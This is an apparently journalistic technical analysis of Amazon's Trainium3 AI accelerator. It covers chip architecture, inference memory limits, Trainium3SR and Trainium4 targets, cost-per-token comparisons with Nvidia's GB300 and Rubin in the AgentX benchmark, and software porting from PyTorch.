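A Trainium3 chip consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*. Each piece has four processing cores and connects to two stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the silicon and holds the model's numbers, known as weights. The cores can't multiply numbers while they are in HBM, so the data has to make a short journey. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*, written for programmers who control the chip directly, describes the parts involved:

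1. Data-movement engines, of which the chip has 128, copy a block of each matrix from HBM into SBUF, the core's working memory. Programmers call such a block a tile. SBUF is SRAM, a type of memory that sits on the chip itself and is much faster than HBM but much smaller. Each core has 32 mebibytes (MiB) of it, or about 34 million bytes.
2. The core loads one tile into its matrix unit, a grid of 128 by 128 small circuits. Each circuit holds its own part of the tile.
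3. The core streams the other tile through the grid. At every tick of the clock, each circuit multiplies the arriving numbers by the ones it holds and adds the products to a running total.
4. The totals leave the grid and enter PSUM, a separate 2 MiB memory for accumulating results. When the matrices are bigger than a tile, the core repeats the process with the next pair of tiles and adds the new totals to those already in PSUM.
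5. When the sum is complete, the core's other engines carry out the next step of the model. The data-movement engines copy the result back to HBM if the core does not need it straight away.

With 8-bit numbers, the grid can multiply a 128-by-512 tile by a 512-by-512 tile in one pass. Each circuit does four multiplications per tick, so the whole grid does 65,536 per tick and the pass takes 512 ticks. At 2.4 billion ticks a second, that is about 0.2 microseconds, not counting the time to load the first tile.

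Those two tiles hold about 330,000 bytes. If the eight cores share the HBM's bandwidth equally, fetching them takes one core more than 0.5 microseconds, about two and a half times as long as multiplying them. If a core fetched new tiles for every pass, its matrix unit would be idle most of the time. Programmers avoid this by keeping tiles in SBUF and reusing them many times. In the 8,192-row example, each tile of the result takes 16 passes, and the core keeps the 15 unfinished totals in PSUM instead of sending them back to HBM.

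Each core also has three engines for work the matrix unit can't do: a vector engine, a scalar engine and a programmable engine for unusual operations. For example, language models use a procedure called attention to work out which earlier words matter for the next one, and attention requires huge numbers of exponentials. Trainium3's vector engine has a new instruction that calculates them four times as fast as the scalar engine.

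### Tiles instead of threads

A GPU spreads its work across thousands of threads, each a short sequence of instructions that works on a few numbers. When one group of threads has to wait for memory, the GPU switches to another. This suits graphics, where each thread can compute the colour of one pixel. In matrix multiplication, though, the threads use overlapping parts of the same data, so software has to coordinate them.

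Nvidia has dealt with this by adding hardware. The SemiAnalysis article *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) lists the main additions since 2017: units that multiply small matrices, an engine that moves tiles between HBM and SRAM, and a dedicated memory for accumulating results. Each has a counterpart in the steps above. Annapurna built Trainium around tiles from the start, while Nvidia moved to a similar design in stages and kept the threads.

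The tile design reduces how much scheduling the hardware does at run time. Software sets in advance which tile goes into SBUF, when it moves and how long it stays. If the tiles are scheduled well, the matrix unit always has data ready, but otherwise it can sit idle because there aren't many other threads to run while it waits. Chen and colleagues say that software used to be a "humongous challenge" for Trainium but no longer is.

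They also tested the data-movement engines. Trainium3 reached its peak HBM bandwidth even when the software moved data in small pieces, which they say is impossible on Nvidia's GPUs. The tests were not fully independent of Amazon, because Annapurna's engineers taught them the architecture and helped validate the experiments. But the benchmark is open source, so others with access to the chips can repeat it.

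### Trainium3's specifications

The speed of an accelerator depends on how many bits it uses for each number. More bits give more precision but take more memory and circuitry. Developers have traditionally trained models with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, but they increasingly use 8 or even 4 bits, especially for inference. Format names usually include the number of bits, as in BF16, FP8 and FP4. Chip companies measure speed in TFLOPS, or trillions of operations a second, and count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations.

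AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* gives these figures for a single chip:

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) | 181 TFLOPS | 183 TFLOPS | Almost none |
| 16-bit arithmetic (BF16) | 667 TFLOPS | 671 TFLOPS | Almost none |
| 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) | 1,299 TFLOPS | 2,517 TFLOPS | 1.9 times |
| 4-bit arithmetic (FP4) | Not supported | 2,517 TFLOPS | New |
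| HBM capacity | 96 GiB | 144 GiB | 1.5 times |
| HBM bandwidth | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | 1.7 times |
| SBUF, all cores | 224 MiB | 256 MiB | 1.1 times |
| Bandwidth of links to other chips | 1.28 TB/s | 2.56 TB/s | 2 times |

The 8-bit figure follows from the chip's design. The chip has eight cores with 16,384 circuits each, and each circuit does four multiplications and four additions per tick. At 2.4 billion ticks a second, that makes 2,517 trillion operations a second. This is a theoretical peak that assumes every circuit is busy at every tick.

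Trainium3 is therefore almost twice as fast as Trainium2 in 8-bit arithmetic but barely any faster in 16-bit. A developer who trains a model entirely in 16-bit numbers would benefit mainly from the new chip's larger memory and faster links. AWS also lists 2,517 TFLOPS for 16-bit "sparse" arithmetic, which applies only when many of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them.

On Trainium3, 4-bit numbers take up less memory than 8-bit ones but don't make arithmetic faster. On its product page, AWS advertises a mode that stores weights in 4 bits and does the arithmetic with 8-bit data, which doubles the rate at which the chip can load weights. To limit the loss of precision, the chip can also use "microscaling" formats, in which each group of 32 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, adding only a quarter of a bit per number.

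AWS's documents give slightly different memory figures. The guide for programmers lists the HBM bandwidth as 4.7 TB/s, about 4% less than the figure in the table. The product page lists the capacity as 144 GB, while the technical pages list 144 GiB, which is about 155 GB. Neither difference affects the conclusions below, which use 4.9 TB/s and 144 GB.

### The UltraServer

A leading model is too big to fit on one chip, and one chip would take far too long to train it. An UltraServer splits the work among many chips, and how well they work together depends on the links between them.

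In a Trainium2 UltraServer, the 64 chips form a block, four chips long in each direction, with links only between neighbours. SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* calls this a 3D torus, because the rows wrap round to connect the last chip in each to the first. Data for a distant chip has to pass through other chips, crossing up to six links. Trainium3 adds switches, which route data between any two chips. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* describes two system sizes, with 64 and 144 chips, and both have the switches.

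The change matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many separate blocks of weights, called "experts", and send each piece of text to only a few of them. Those experts could be on any chip, and the choice changes constantly, so a network that connects each chip only to its neighbours soon becomes congested. The new switches bring the delay between two chips to under 10 microseconds, according to Electronic Specifier's *Key features of AWS’ new AI chip, Trainium3*.

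Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) gives the 144-chip version a peak speed of 362 PFLOPS (thousands of TFLOPS) in 8-bit arithmetic, the sum of its chips' peak speeds. That is 4.4 times the speed of the Trainium2 machine, because each chip is 1.9 times as fast and there are 2.25 times as many. It has nearly 21 TB of HBM. On paper, it matches an Nvidia system of 72 GPUs, each with almost twice the peak speed of a Trainium3 chip.

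Performance on real workloads doesn't always match these ratios. Electronic Specifier reports that customers running GPT-OSS, a freely downloadable mixture-of-experts model, got about three times as much output per chip as with Trainium2. That is a bigger gain than the increase in either arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth, so the switches, the extra memory or better software must account for some of it.

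Power use is harder to determine because Amazon advertises a ratio, saying the Trainium3 UltraServer is four times as energy-efficient as the Trainium2 version. If that meant peak arithmetic per watt, the Trainium3 machine, which is 4.4 times as fast, would use only 10% more power, and each chip would use about half as much as a Trainium2. That is hard to believe of a chip with the same 16-bit speed, nearly twice the 8-bit speed and more memory. Amazon more likely measured the energy used for a particular job, such as generating text with a certain model. Anyone planning a building for these machines would need the actual wattage.

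According to SemiAnalysis, AWS chooses air or liquid cooling, whichever has the lowest total cost for a given client and data centre. Having both options could help external sales, since many older data centres have no pipes for liquid cooling.

### Why memory speed limits inference

A model writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips must read every weight the model uses. If only one person is waiting for an answer, the chips multiply each weight only about once before moving on to the next. They can't reuse tiles as they do in large multiplications, so memory speed limits how fast the model can answer.

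One example is the Ergo model, which Amazon released on 1 December for software engineering and AI agents (Amazon, 2026). Its weights are open, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware.

Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion weights, of which it uses 55 billion for each token. Xie and colleagues report that it has 256 experts, from which it picks eight for each token, and one more that it always uses. If the 256 are all the same size, the chosen eight account for about 34 billion of the 55 billion weights, and the other 21 billion are the same for every token.

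Suppose that each weight takes up one byte (8 bits) and that one user has the machine to themselves:

- All of Ergo's weights take up 1,100 GB. At 144 GB per chip, that fills 7.6 chips, so the model needs at least eight.
- Eight chips can together read 8 × 4.9 = 39.2 TB from HBM every second.
- Each token requires 55 GB of weights, and reading them takes 55 GB ÷ 39.2 TB/s = 1.4 milliseconds.
- The user can therefore receive at most about 710 tokens a second.

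The arithmetic for each token, one multiplication and one addition per weight, comes to 110 billion operations, which eight chips at peak speed could finish in about 5.5 microseconds. Reading the weights takes more than 250 times as long, so the matrix units would be idle more than 99% of the time when serving one user. Doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double that user's tokens per second, while matrix units twice as fast would make almost no difference.

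Several simplifications make 710 too high. HBM rarely delivers its full bandwidth for long, and the eight chips can't always share the reading equally. The chips also have to exchange results at every layer of the model and read stored data about the conversation, which grows with the conversation's length. Ergo reduces this extra reading by having three out of every four attention layers use only recent text.

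Other assumptions make the figure too low. With 4-bit weights, the chips would read half as many bytes per token, and the ceiling would double to about 1,400. Using more chips would also raise it. Developers can also have a small, fast model predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks together while reading its weights only once. Ergo's activation function may help too. Xie and colleagues point out that Ergo uses an unusually simple function between layers, which turns every negative number into zero, and software can sometimes skip calculations involving those zeros.

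Amazon says Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on Trainium3, a little over half the ceiling in the example. This suggests the calculation is in the right range, though the comparison is rough because Amazon's setup may use more or fewer chips, or different number formats.

Cloud companies rarely give one user a whole machine. They serve many people at once, so each time the chips read the weights, they produce a token for every user. With a mixture of experts, however, different users' tokens go to different experts, so the chips must read more of the weights. If 100 people use Ergo at once and their tokens spread evenly, the chips have to read nearly all 1,100 GB for each round of tokens, which takes 28 milliseconds. Each user then gets about 36 tokens a second, a twentieth of what a single user could get alone. The machine produces five times as many tokens in total, which makes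 each token cheaper, so operators have to choose between speed and cost.

### Trainium3SR: a second chip for fast answers

Amazon uses the name Trainium3SR both for a new chip and for the system that pairs it with Trainium3. The new chip keeps its data in SRAM, next to the circuits that do the arithmetic, so it doesn't have to fetch the data from HBM.

Dotson explains that the two chips split inference by phase. Trainium3 handles the first phase, "prefill", in which the model processes the user's whole prompt. All the text is available at the start, so the chips can read each weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens. On the eight chips in the example, the arithmetic for a 10,000-token prompt would take about 55 milliseconds at peak speed, while reading all of Ergo's weights once would take 28. Arithmetic is therefore the limit in prefill, and Trainium3 has plenty of capacity for it.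 The SRAM chip handles the second phase, "decode", in which the model writes its answer. Each token depends on the one before, so the weights have to be read again and again.

With both chips, Ergo reaches up to 2,200 tokens a second, five and a half times its speed on Trainium3 alone. At one byte per weight, that speed requires reading about 121 TB of weights a second, which equals the combined HBM bandwidth of 25 Trainium3 chips.

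An operator could therefore try to get the same speed by spreading Ergo over 25 or more ordinary chips, but exchanging results between them would take too long. At 2,200 tokens a second, each token has to be produced in 0.45 milliseconds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has 60 layers, its chips exchange results twice per layer and each exchange takes 5 microseconds. The exchanges alone would take 0.6 milliseconds per token, so this machine could not reach 2,200 tokens a second even if its memory were infinitely fast.

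The drawback of SRAM is that it takes up much more space than HBM. A bit of SRAM normally takes six transistors, compared with one transistor and a capacitor in HBM. Trainium3 has 256 MiB of SBUF, so holding all of Ergo in SBUF would take about 4,100 chips. Trainium3SR must have much more SRAM per chip, use many chips, or keep part of the model elsewhere. Its cost per token depends heavily on which of these it does, and Amazon has not yet set a price for the service, which it calls Turbo mode.

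According to 凤凰网, the 2,200 figure is also a peak for a model that Amazon designed together with the chip. Other models may gain less. DeSantis said that Amazon will optimise more models for Trainium3SR and add capacity in the new year (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

Faster token generation helps agents most, because an agent may write many thousands of tokens before it finishes a task. But an agent also spends time running programs and waiting for results. On Amazon's internal software engineering test, Ergo takes an average of 14.3 minutes per task. If it spent half of that time generating tokens at 400 a second, Trainium3SR at its peak would cut the total to about 8.5 minutes. A five-and-a-half-fold increase in token speed would therefore make the whole task only about 1.7 times as fast.

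### What Trainium4 is supposed to deliver

Amazon expects Trainium4 UltraServers to enter production starting in the second half of 2027. Since December 2025 it has raised its target for computing performance from six times Trainium3's to ten, and its target for memory bandwidth from four times to five. The implied figures below are estimates, calculated by multiplying AWS's Trainium3 specifications by the target multiples.

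| | Trainium3 | Trainium4 target | Implied figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-bit arithmetic per chip | 2,517 TFLOPS | 10 times | About 25,200 TFLOPS |
| HBM bandwidth per chip | 4.9 TB/s | 5 times | 24.5 TB/s |
| HBM capacity per chip | 144 GB | 2 times | 288 GB |
| Link bandwidth per chip | 2.56 TB/s | 2 times | 5.1 TB/s |
| Chips linked as one machine | 144 | Up to 1,152 | 1,152 |

Garman promised "10-times higher FP4 compute" for Trainium4 in his keynote, as quoted by Haranas, though many reports say only that it will have ten times the performance. The older target of six times was also for 4-bit arithmetic, according to Wccftech's *Amazon Is All In in the Race for a Competitive ASIC Portfolio*, so the increase to ten is a real improvement in the plan rather than the result of a change in number format.

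The comparison with Trainium3 is less straightforward, because Trainium3 handles 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones, whereas chips designed for 4-bit arithmetic typically handle them twice as fast. If Trainium4 does that, the headline tenfold speedup over Trainium3 in 4-bit arithmetic would be only fivefold in 8-bit. A customer who trains in 16-bit numbers can't tell from the target how much faster Trainium4 will be, and the gain could be small, since 16-bit speed barely changed with Trainium3.

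The memory targets don't depend on the format, and they matter more to someone waiting for an answer. At 288 GB per chip, four Trainium4 chips could hold Ergo at one byte per weight. Together they would read 98 TB a second, which would raise the single-user ceiling from about 710 tokens a second to about 1,780 with half as many chips. Eight chips would double that. Even so, 凤凰网 reports that AWS plans to use Trainium4 for prompts, as it does Trainium3, and to use Trainium3SR to write answers when speed matters. AWS evidently expects SRAM to keep its lead for fast answers. Graviton processors will run the software tools that agents call.

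Because arithmetic will grow twice as much as memory bandwidth, programmers will also have to reuse each tile about twice as often to keep the matrix units busy. Training and prefill allow plenty of reuse, so they should benefit most from the ten-fold increase.

AWS also plans to ease the pressure on memory by packing more information into each bit. When software shrinks weights to 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. Simple methods space these values evenly, although most weights cluster around the middle and few are at the extremes. In AWS's tests, even spacing had an effective precision of 78%, so the 4 bits carried about 3 bits of information. Placing more of the values near the middle raised this to 84%. Trainium4 will include Computed Permutation Trellis Coding, which encodes up to 256 weights together and reaches 98%. The chip will decode the weights in hardware, adding almost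 no work for the engines that do the arithmetic.

Customers could use the method to get better answers from a 4-bit model. They could also drop to 3 bits, keep roughly the quality of an ordinary 4-bit model, and read a quarter fewer bytes for each token. AWS says the same coding shrinks the data a model stores about a conversation to less than a third of its size, with almost no effect on quality. The chip could then handle longer conversations, or more of them at once.

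Trainium4's power use is as unclear as Trainium3's. Garman said the chip would be twice as power-efficient. If he meant for 4-bit arithmetic, a chip that does ten times as much of it will draw five times as much power and be far harder to cool. If he meant by another measure, the increase could be much smaller. For an outside data centre, power use may matter more than any of the speed targets, because a building's power supply and cooling are slow and expensive to change.

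AWS also plans to link up to 1,152 Trainium4 chips, eight times as many as in the largest Trainium3 UltraServer. At the target speed, they would do 80 times as much 4-bit arithmetic. A machine of that size will often have a broken part somewhere, so AWS is building spare capacity into its components to keep long training runs going. Amazon has also said that Trainium4 will support NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's technology for connecting chips, according to ETCentric's *Amazon Rolls Out New AI Chips, UltraServers and AI Factories*. Few buyers outside AWS are likely to want 1,152 chips in one machine, but those training the largest models might.

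## Is Trainium cheaper to run than Nvidia's chips?

In a November 2026 test of coding agents, Trainium3 produced about twice as much output per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, did better than both. The test covered only inference, and its cost figures assume that a giant cloud company owns the chips. An outside buyer would also have to pay Amazon's profit margin.

### Output per dollar

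A slow chip can be a better buy than a fast one if it costs much less to run. To compare them, analysts take each chip's output per second and divide it by its hourly total cost of ownership. That cost spreads the purchase price over the chip's life and adds power, cooling, networking and housing. For a language model, the output is tokens:

tokens per dollar = tokens per second × 3,600 ÷ cost per hour

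Suppose, using invented numbers, that one chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and costs $4.00 an hour, while a second produces 600 tokens a second and costs $1.40 an hour. The first produces 900,000 tokens per dollar and the second about 1.54 million. The second chip has 60% of the output at 35% of the cost, so it produces 71% more tokens per dollar (0.60 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 1.71), and each token costs 42% less. Chip companies advertise both kinds of percentage, and the increase in tokens per dollar is always larger than the matching drop in cost per token.

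The comparison is fair only if users get their answers equally fast on both chips, since operators can trade speed for cost.

### How SemiAnalysis ran the test

SemiAnalysis publishes a set of inference benchmarks called InferenceX. The part for AI agents, AgentX, replays real work sessions. According to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra's *AgentX* (2026), it works as follows:

1. SemiAnalysis's employees sent their work with coding agents through a program that recorded every request and its timing. They collected more than 8,000 sessions, representing over $3 million of spending on AI models.
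2. The firm chose 393 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It removed the text for privacy but kept the length and timing of each request and a record of which passages repeated earlier ones.
3. Another program fills the gaps with synthetic coding text and replays many sessions at once on the system under test. It starts each session partway through, so that the system already has conversations in memory, and then measures for an hour.
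4. The testers repeat this with different numbers of simultaneous sessions. More sessions make the answers slower and cheaper, so the results form a curve of cost against speed.

The median request contained 142,000 tokens because an agent resends the whole conversation at every step, while the median answer contained only 444. The system can reuse stored work for most of each request, so the test results depend heavily on how well it stores and finds that work. About 44% of the sessions started helper agents, whose requests arrive in bursts and often have no stored work to reuse.

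Some systems use a small model to guess several tokens ahead, and its guesses may be unusually good or bad on the synthetic text. AgentX therefore sets the share of correct guesses using a separate test on real coding tasks.

### The Trainium3 result

*Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results on 25 November. The test used GLM-5.2/5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with 744 billion weights stored as 4-bit numbers, running on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for inference. The comparison included Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which links 72 GPUs, as well as its B300 and AMD's MI355X.

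About nine in ten users would get at least the speeds below. The last column is an estimate, calculated by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the two chips' hourly costs.

| Tokens per second for each user | Trainium3's output per dollar (GB300 = 1) | Implied output per chip (GB300 = 100%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 140 | 1.98 | 90% |
| About 190 | 2.18 | 99% |
| About 250 | 2.28 | 104% |
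| About 350 | 2.01 | 91% |

"About twice" summarizes the whole curve better than 2.28, which many reports quote. That figure is the peak, near the middle of the range.

SemiAnalysis estimates that owning a Trainium3 chip costs $1.05 an hour, compared with $2.31 for a GB300 GPU, $2.26 for the B300, $1.86 for the GB200 (an earlier version of the GB300) and $1.50 for the MI355X. Trainium3 did roughly the same work as a GB300 GPU for 45% of the cost, so nearly all of its advantage came from its lower cost. The 4% lead in the headline of EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) probably refers to output per chip, since the difference at the peak was also 4%.

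Matching a GB300 GPU chip for chip is still impressive, because the GPU has almost twice Trainium3's peak arithmetic speed on paper. Faisal reports that SemiAnalysis credited the way Amazon spreads a model's experts across many chips. Chen and colleagues also point to how efficiently Trainium3 reads its memory.

The hourly costs are estimates from SemiAnalysis's model of the industry. If Trainium3 costs 20% more than the firm estimates, its peak advantage falls from 2.28 to 1.9.

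### A slower start

Trainium3 takes longer than Nvidia's GB300 to begin its answers. At the peak, nine in ten requests got their first token within 4.5 seconds on Trainium3 and within 1.8 seconds on the GB300, according to EconoTimes. Quilici and colleagues say that most live services for agents take 0.2 to 5 seconds to return a first token, so Trainium3 is close to the upper limit.

At 250 tokens a second, a typical 444-token answer takes 1.8 seconds to write. With the delays above, the user would wait 6.3 seconds in total on Trainium3 and 3.6 on the GB300. A 2,200-token answer takes 8.8 seconds to write, so the totals are 13.3 and 10.6 seconds. Trainium3's slower start matters less for long answers, but agents mostly write short ones and may make hundreds of requests in a session.

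Chen and colleagues call Trainium3 "very competitive" on total response time but say the delay before the first token needs work. Both can be true because the longest answers dominate AgentX's measure of total time. An operator who needed a faster start could put fewer users on each machine, but would lose some of the cost advantage.

### How firm is the result?

SemiAnalysis called the Trainium3 figures an "official preview" that might change as it continued to validate them. Amazon submitted the figures itself, as chip companies often do, and had an incentive to tune its software for the test first. SemiAnalysis publishes the benchmark's code, along with logs and accuracy checks for each result, so outsiders can check for problems.

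The tests that Annapurna's engineers helped validate were microbenchmarks, which time individual parts of the chip. The per-dollar figures come from the separate AgentX runs.

Nvidia can improve its results too. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that after Google's TPU beat the GB300 on another model, Nvidia had engineers and AI agents working nights and weekends on a response. The GB300's first new result was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than the TPU's over most of the curve. But software can make a big difference in this test. Quilici and colleagues report that in one AgentX run, a change to how the software scheduled work raised output by 141%, although users waited longer for the first token. A gain of that size without the extra wait would eliminate Trainium3's advantage over the GB300.

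Relative cost also depends on the model. Before the dashboard included Trainium3, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* compared several Nvidia systems at 50 tokens a second. The GB300 was 54% more expensive per token than Nvidia's older B200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but 63% cheaper on Kimi K3, a much larger model. A twofold advantage on GLM is therefore weak evidence of a similar advantage on any other model.

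### Where does Vera Rubin stand?

Chen and colleagues write that Trainium3 beat every accelerator except Vera Rubin at every speed, while Faisal writes that Rubin was not in the test. The accounts differ because the headline comparison left Rubin out, but Nvidia's own results for Rubin appear on the same dashboard. Faisal reports that, in those results, Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3.

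Rubin therefore produces more tokens per dollar than Trainium3, but its lead may be smaller than 3.3 times. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates that a Rubin GPU costs its owner $3.57 an hour, 3.4 times as much as a Trainium3 chip. To produce 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar, each Rubin GPU would have to produce about 11 times as many tokens as a Trainium3 chip, and so about 11 times as many as a GB300 GPU, which Trainium3 roughly matches. Yet Rubin has only 2.8 times the GB300's memory bandwidth, and twice the 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic speed of Blackwell, the GB300's generation. Better software and more memory for stored conversations may explain some of the difference.

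Another likely reason is the speed at which Nvidia made the comparison. As a system approaches the fastest speed it can offer each user, its output falls sharply, so any newer system looks far better. Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin's tokens were five times cheaper than the GB300's at 300 tokens a second, a speed the GB300 could barely reach. The same effect may explain the result in Koparkar's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (2026), a post on Nvidia's blog that claims up to 35 times lower cost per token than the GB300 on AgentX. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result when Nvidia published it.

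Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin's tokens cost about a third as much as the GB200's at 200 to 250 tokens a second. If Rubin's advantage over the GB300 were also threefold, it would be only about 1.3 times as good as Trainium3 per dollar. That estimate is rough too, since CoreWeave, a cloud company, took the measurements on a pre-production machine running an older model on single questions instead of agent sessions. By the two calculations, Rubin is anywhere from 1.3 to 3.3 times as good as Trainium3 per dollar.

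### What does one chip cost?

SemiAnalysis puts a Trainium3 chip at $20,000 to $25,000 and a "comparable" GB200 at about $53,000, according to TechSpot. These figures could be prices or costs. "GB200" could mean the module Nvidia gives that name, which has two GPUs and a general-purpose processor, or one GPU in a GB200 system, since people use the name for both.

If $53,000 buys two GPUs, each costs $26,500, and Trainium3 is only 6% to 25% cheaper. If $53,000 buys one GPU, Trainium3 costs less than half as much. An older Wccftech article, *Amazon Aims To Undercut NVIDIA’s Latest Blackwell AI GPUs*, gives analysts' estimates of at least $30,000 for a single Blackwell GPU and $60,000 to $70,000 for a GB200, which suggests that the $53,000 is for the two-GPU module.

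Judging by SemiAnalysis's hourly costs, however, $53,000 is most likely what a large buyer pays for one GPU, including its share of the rack and networking. Over five years of continuous use, Trainium3's $20,000 to $25,000 comes to between $0.46 and $0.57 an hour, which leaves $0.48 to $0.59 of its $1.05 hourly cost for power, housing and everything else. For the GB200, $53,000 comes to $1.21 an hour and leaves a similar amount, $0.65 of its $1.86. If each GPU cost $26,500, the remainder would be $1.25, more than twice Trainium3's.

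The Trainium3 figure of $20,000 to $25,000 is most likely Amazon's cost, because Amazon had not set a selling price and the figure fits the hourly cost of a company that makes its own chips. If so, the comparison is between Amazon's cost, with no profit margin, and a price that includes Nvidia's profit margin.

### Do Amazon's own claims hold up?

Jassy claimed a 30% improvement in price-performance for Trainium2, while Kris King, another Amazon executive, told AFP of a cost cut of "up to 40%", which is the larger claim. When Trainium3 launched, the Wall Street Journal wrote that the chip could reduce costs by up to 50%, according to ETCentric.

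| Figure | Output per dollar (comparable GPUs = 1) | Cost of the same work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jassy on Trainium2 | About 1.3 | 23% lower |
| King on Trainium | Up to 1.67 | Up to 40% lower |
| Trainium3 at launch | Up to 2 | Up to 50% lower |
| AgentX, Trainium3 against the GB300 | 1.98 to 2.28 | 49% to 56% lower |

For inference on Trainium3, the AgentX result is better than the 30% and 40% claims and roughly equal to the launch claim. It does not cover Trainium2, the chip Jassy was describing.

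The claims may also measure different things. Customers who rent Trainium pay AWS's prices, while AgentX uses the cost of owning the chips. A modest saving for customers is compatible with a large cost advantage for AWS. For example, if Trainium costs AWS half as much as a GPU for the same work and AWS charges 23% less for it, the customer gets Jassy's 30% improvement and AWS keeps the rest of the saving.

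Training is harder to judge because AgentX doesn't measure it. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, write that Trainium has historically been great for inference but not the best fit for research training, where developers constantly try new model designs. After using the newer software for several weeks, they found it much better, though still far less mature than Nvidia's. The hourly figures also leave out the cost of the time engineers spend adapting their programs.

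### How much margin could Amazon add?

AgentX's costs are for what SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* calls an "owning hyperscaler", meaning one of the largest cloud companies using its own machines, which for Trainium3 is Amazon. An outside buyer would pay whatever Amazon charged, and Xie and colleagues argue that rival chip companies' "huge markups" leave Amazon plenty of room in setting that price.

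The estimates above give a sense of how much. Suppose that a Trainium3 chip costs Amazon $22,500 and lasts five years, that the other costs stay at about $0.54 an hour, and that the buyer's alternative is a GB300 at $2.31 an hour. The selling prices below are invented.

| Price to the buyer | Trainium3's cost per hour | Output per dollar (GB300 = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $22,500 (no margin) | $1.05 | 1.98 to 2.28 |
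| $45,000 (twice the cost) | $1.56 | 1.33 to 1.53 |
| $67,500 (three times the cost) | $2.08 | 1.00 to 1.15 |

Amazon could therefore charge twice what each chip costs it and still offer buyers at least a third more output per dollar than the GB300. If it charged three times its cost, most of that advantage would disappear, and few companies would switch suppliers for the remainder.

Google's TPU offers some evidence that a cloud company's chip can stay competitive after the seller takes a profit. Shan and colleagues report their TPU results for external customers. In one test with 8-bit numbers, the TPU still produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's B200 and B300 and AMD's MI355X. Nvidia's chips did better than the TPU on the same model when they used 4-bit numbers, but with some loss of quality.

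Higher electricity and building costs would probably reduce Trainium3's advantage less than Amazon's margin would, since buyers would pay them for Nvidia's machines too. If those costs rose by half, a Trainium3 priced at $45,000 would cost about $1.83 an hour. Assuming the GB300's running costs are about $0.70 an hour, its total would rise to $2.66 an hour. Trainium3's advantage would then be 1.3 to 1.5 times, almost the same as before. That could change if one system used much more power than the other, and Amazon has not published Trainium3's wattage.

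The effect of financing is harder to predict. Higher interest rates favour Trainium because they add more to the cost of a more expensive chip. But lenders can look up what used Nvidia GPUs sell for, while Trainium has no resale market. If lenders charged more for that reason, or assumed a shorter useful life, the buyer would lose part of the saving. Smaller companies may also pay more for Nvidia's systems than hyperscalers do, which would give Amazon more room to undercut Nvidia.

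### Which Nvidia chips will Trainium face in late 2027?

By late 2027, buyers will be comparing Trainium mainly with Rubin. Nvidia already had Rubin running in 2026, so it will have had at least another year to improve the software. Nvidia's March 2025 roadmap also scheduled a larger version, Rubin Ultra, for the second half of 2027 and the next design, Feynman, for 2028. Ibarra and colleagues expect that programmers will have to rewrite much of their low-level software for Feynman, so the chip may take time to reach full speed.

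Even if Amazon sold Trainium3 at cost, Rubin would produce 1.3 to 3.3 times as much output per dollar. If Amazon charged twice its cost, Rubin would produce 1.9 to 4.9 times as much. Trainium3 could still appeal to a company that would otherwise buy GB300s, or one that couldn't get enough Rubin systems.

Trainium4 has a better chance of matching Rubin's output per dollar. AWS now aims to give it five times Trainium3's memory bandwidth, up from the four times it promised in December 2025. If AWS meets the new target and output rises as much as bandwidth, the most Trainium4 could cost its owner and still match Rubin depends on Rubin's lead over Trainium3. If that lead is 1.3 times, the limit is about $4.00 an hour, including Amazon's margin. If it is 3.3 times, Trainium4 would have to cost less than $1.60 an hour. With only a fourfold increase in bandwidth, those limits would fall to about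 $3.20 and $1.30.

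## How hard is it to move software from Nvidia to Trainium?

A program written entirely in standard PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building AI models, may need only one line changed to run on Trainium. Software that depends on code written specially for Nvidia's GPUs takes longer to move, sometimes months, and tuning it to run fast takes longer still.

### From PyTorch to the chip

PyTorch is a free toolkit for the programming language Python. *Amazon targets Trainium gains with new TorchNeuron developer tool* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that 85% of AI researchers and developers use PyTorch. A PyTorch program describes a model as a series of operators, such as "multiply these matrices" or "add these numbers". Other software has to turn the operators into instructions for a particular chip.

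A single layer of a simple model might use three operators, which multiply its input by the weights, add another set of numbers and replace every negative result with zero. A part of PyTorch called the dispatcher selects the version of each operator written for the chip in use. A compiler then translates operators into instructions that the chip can execute.

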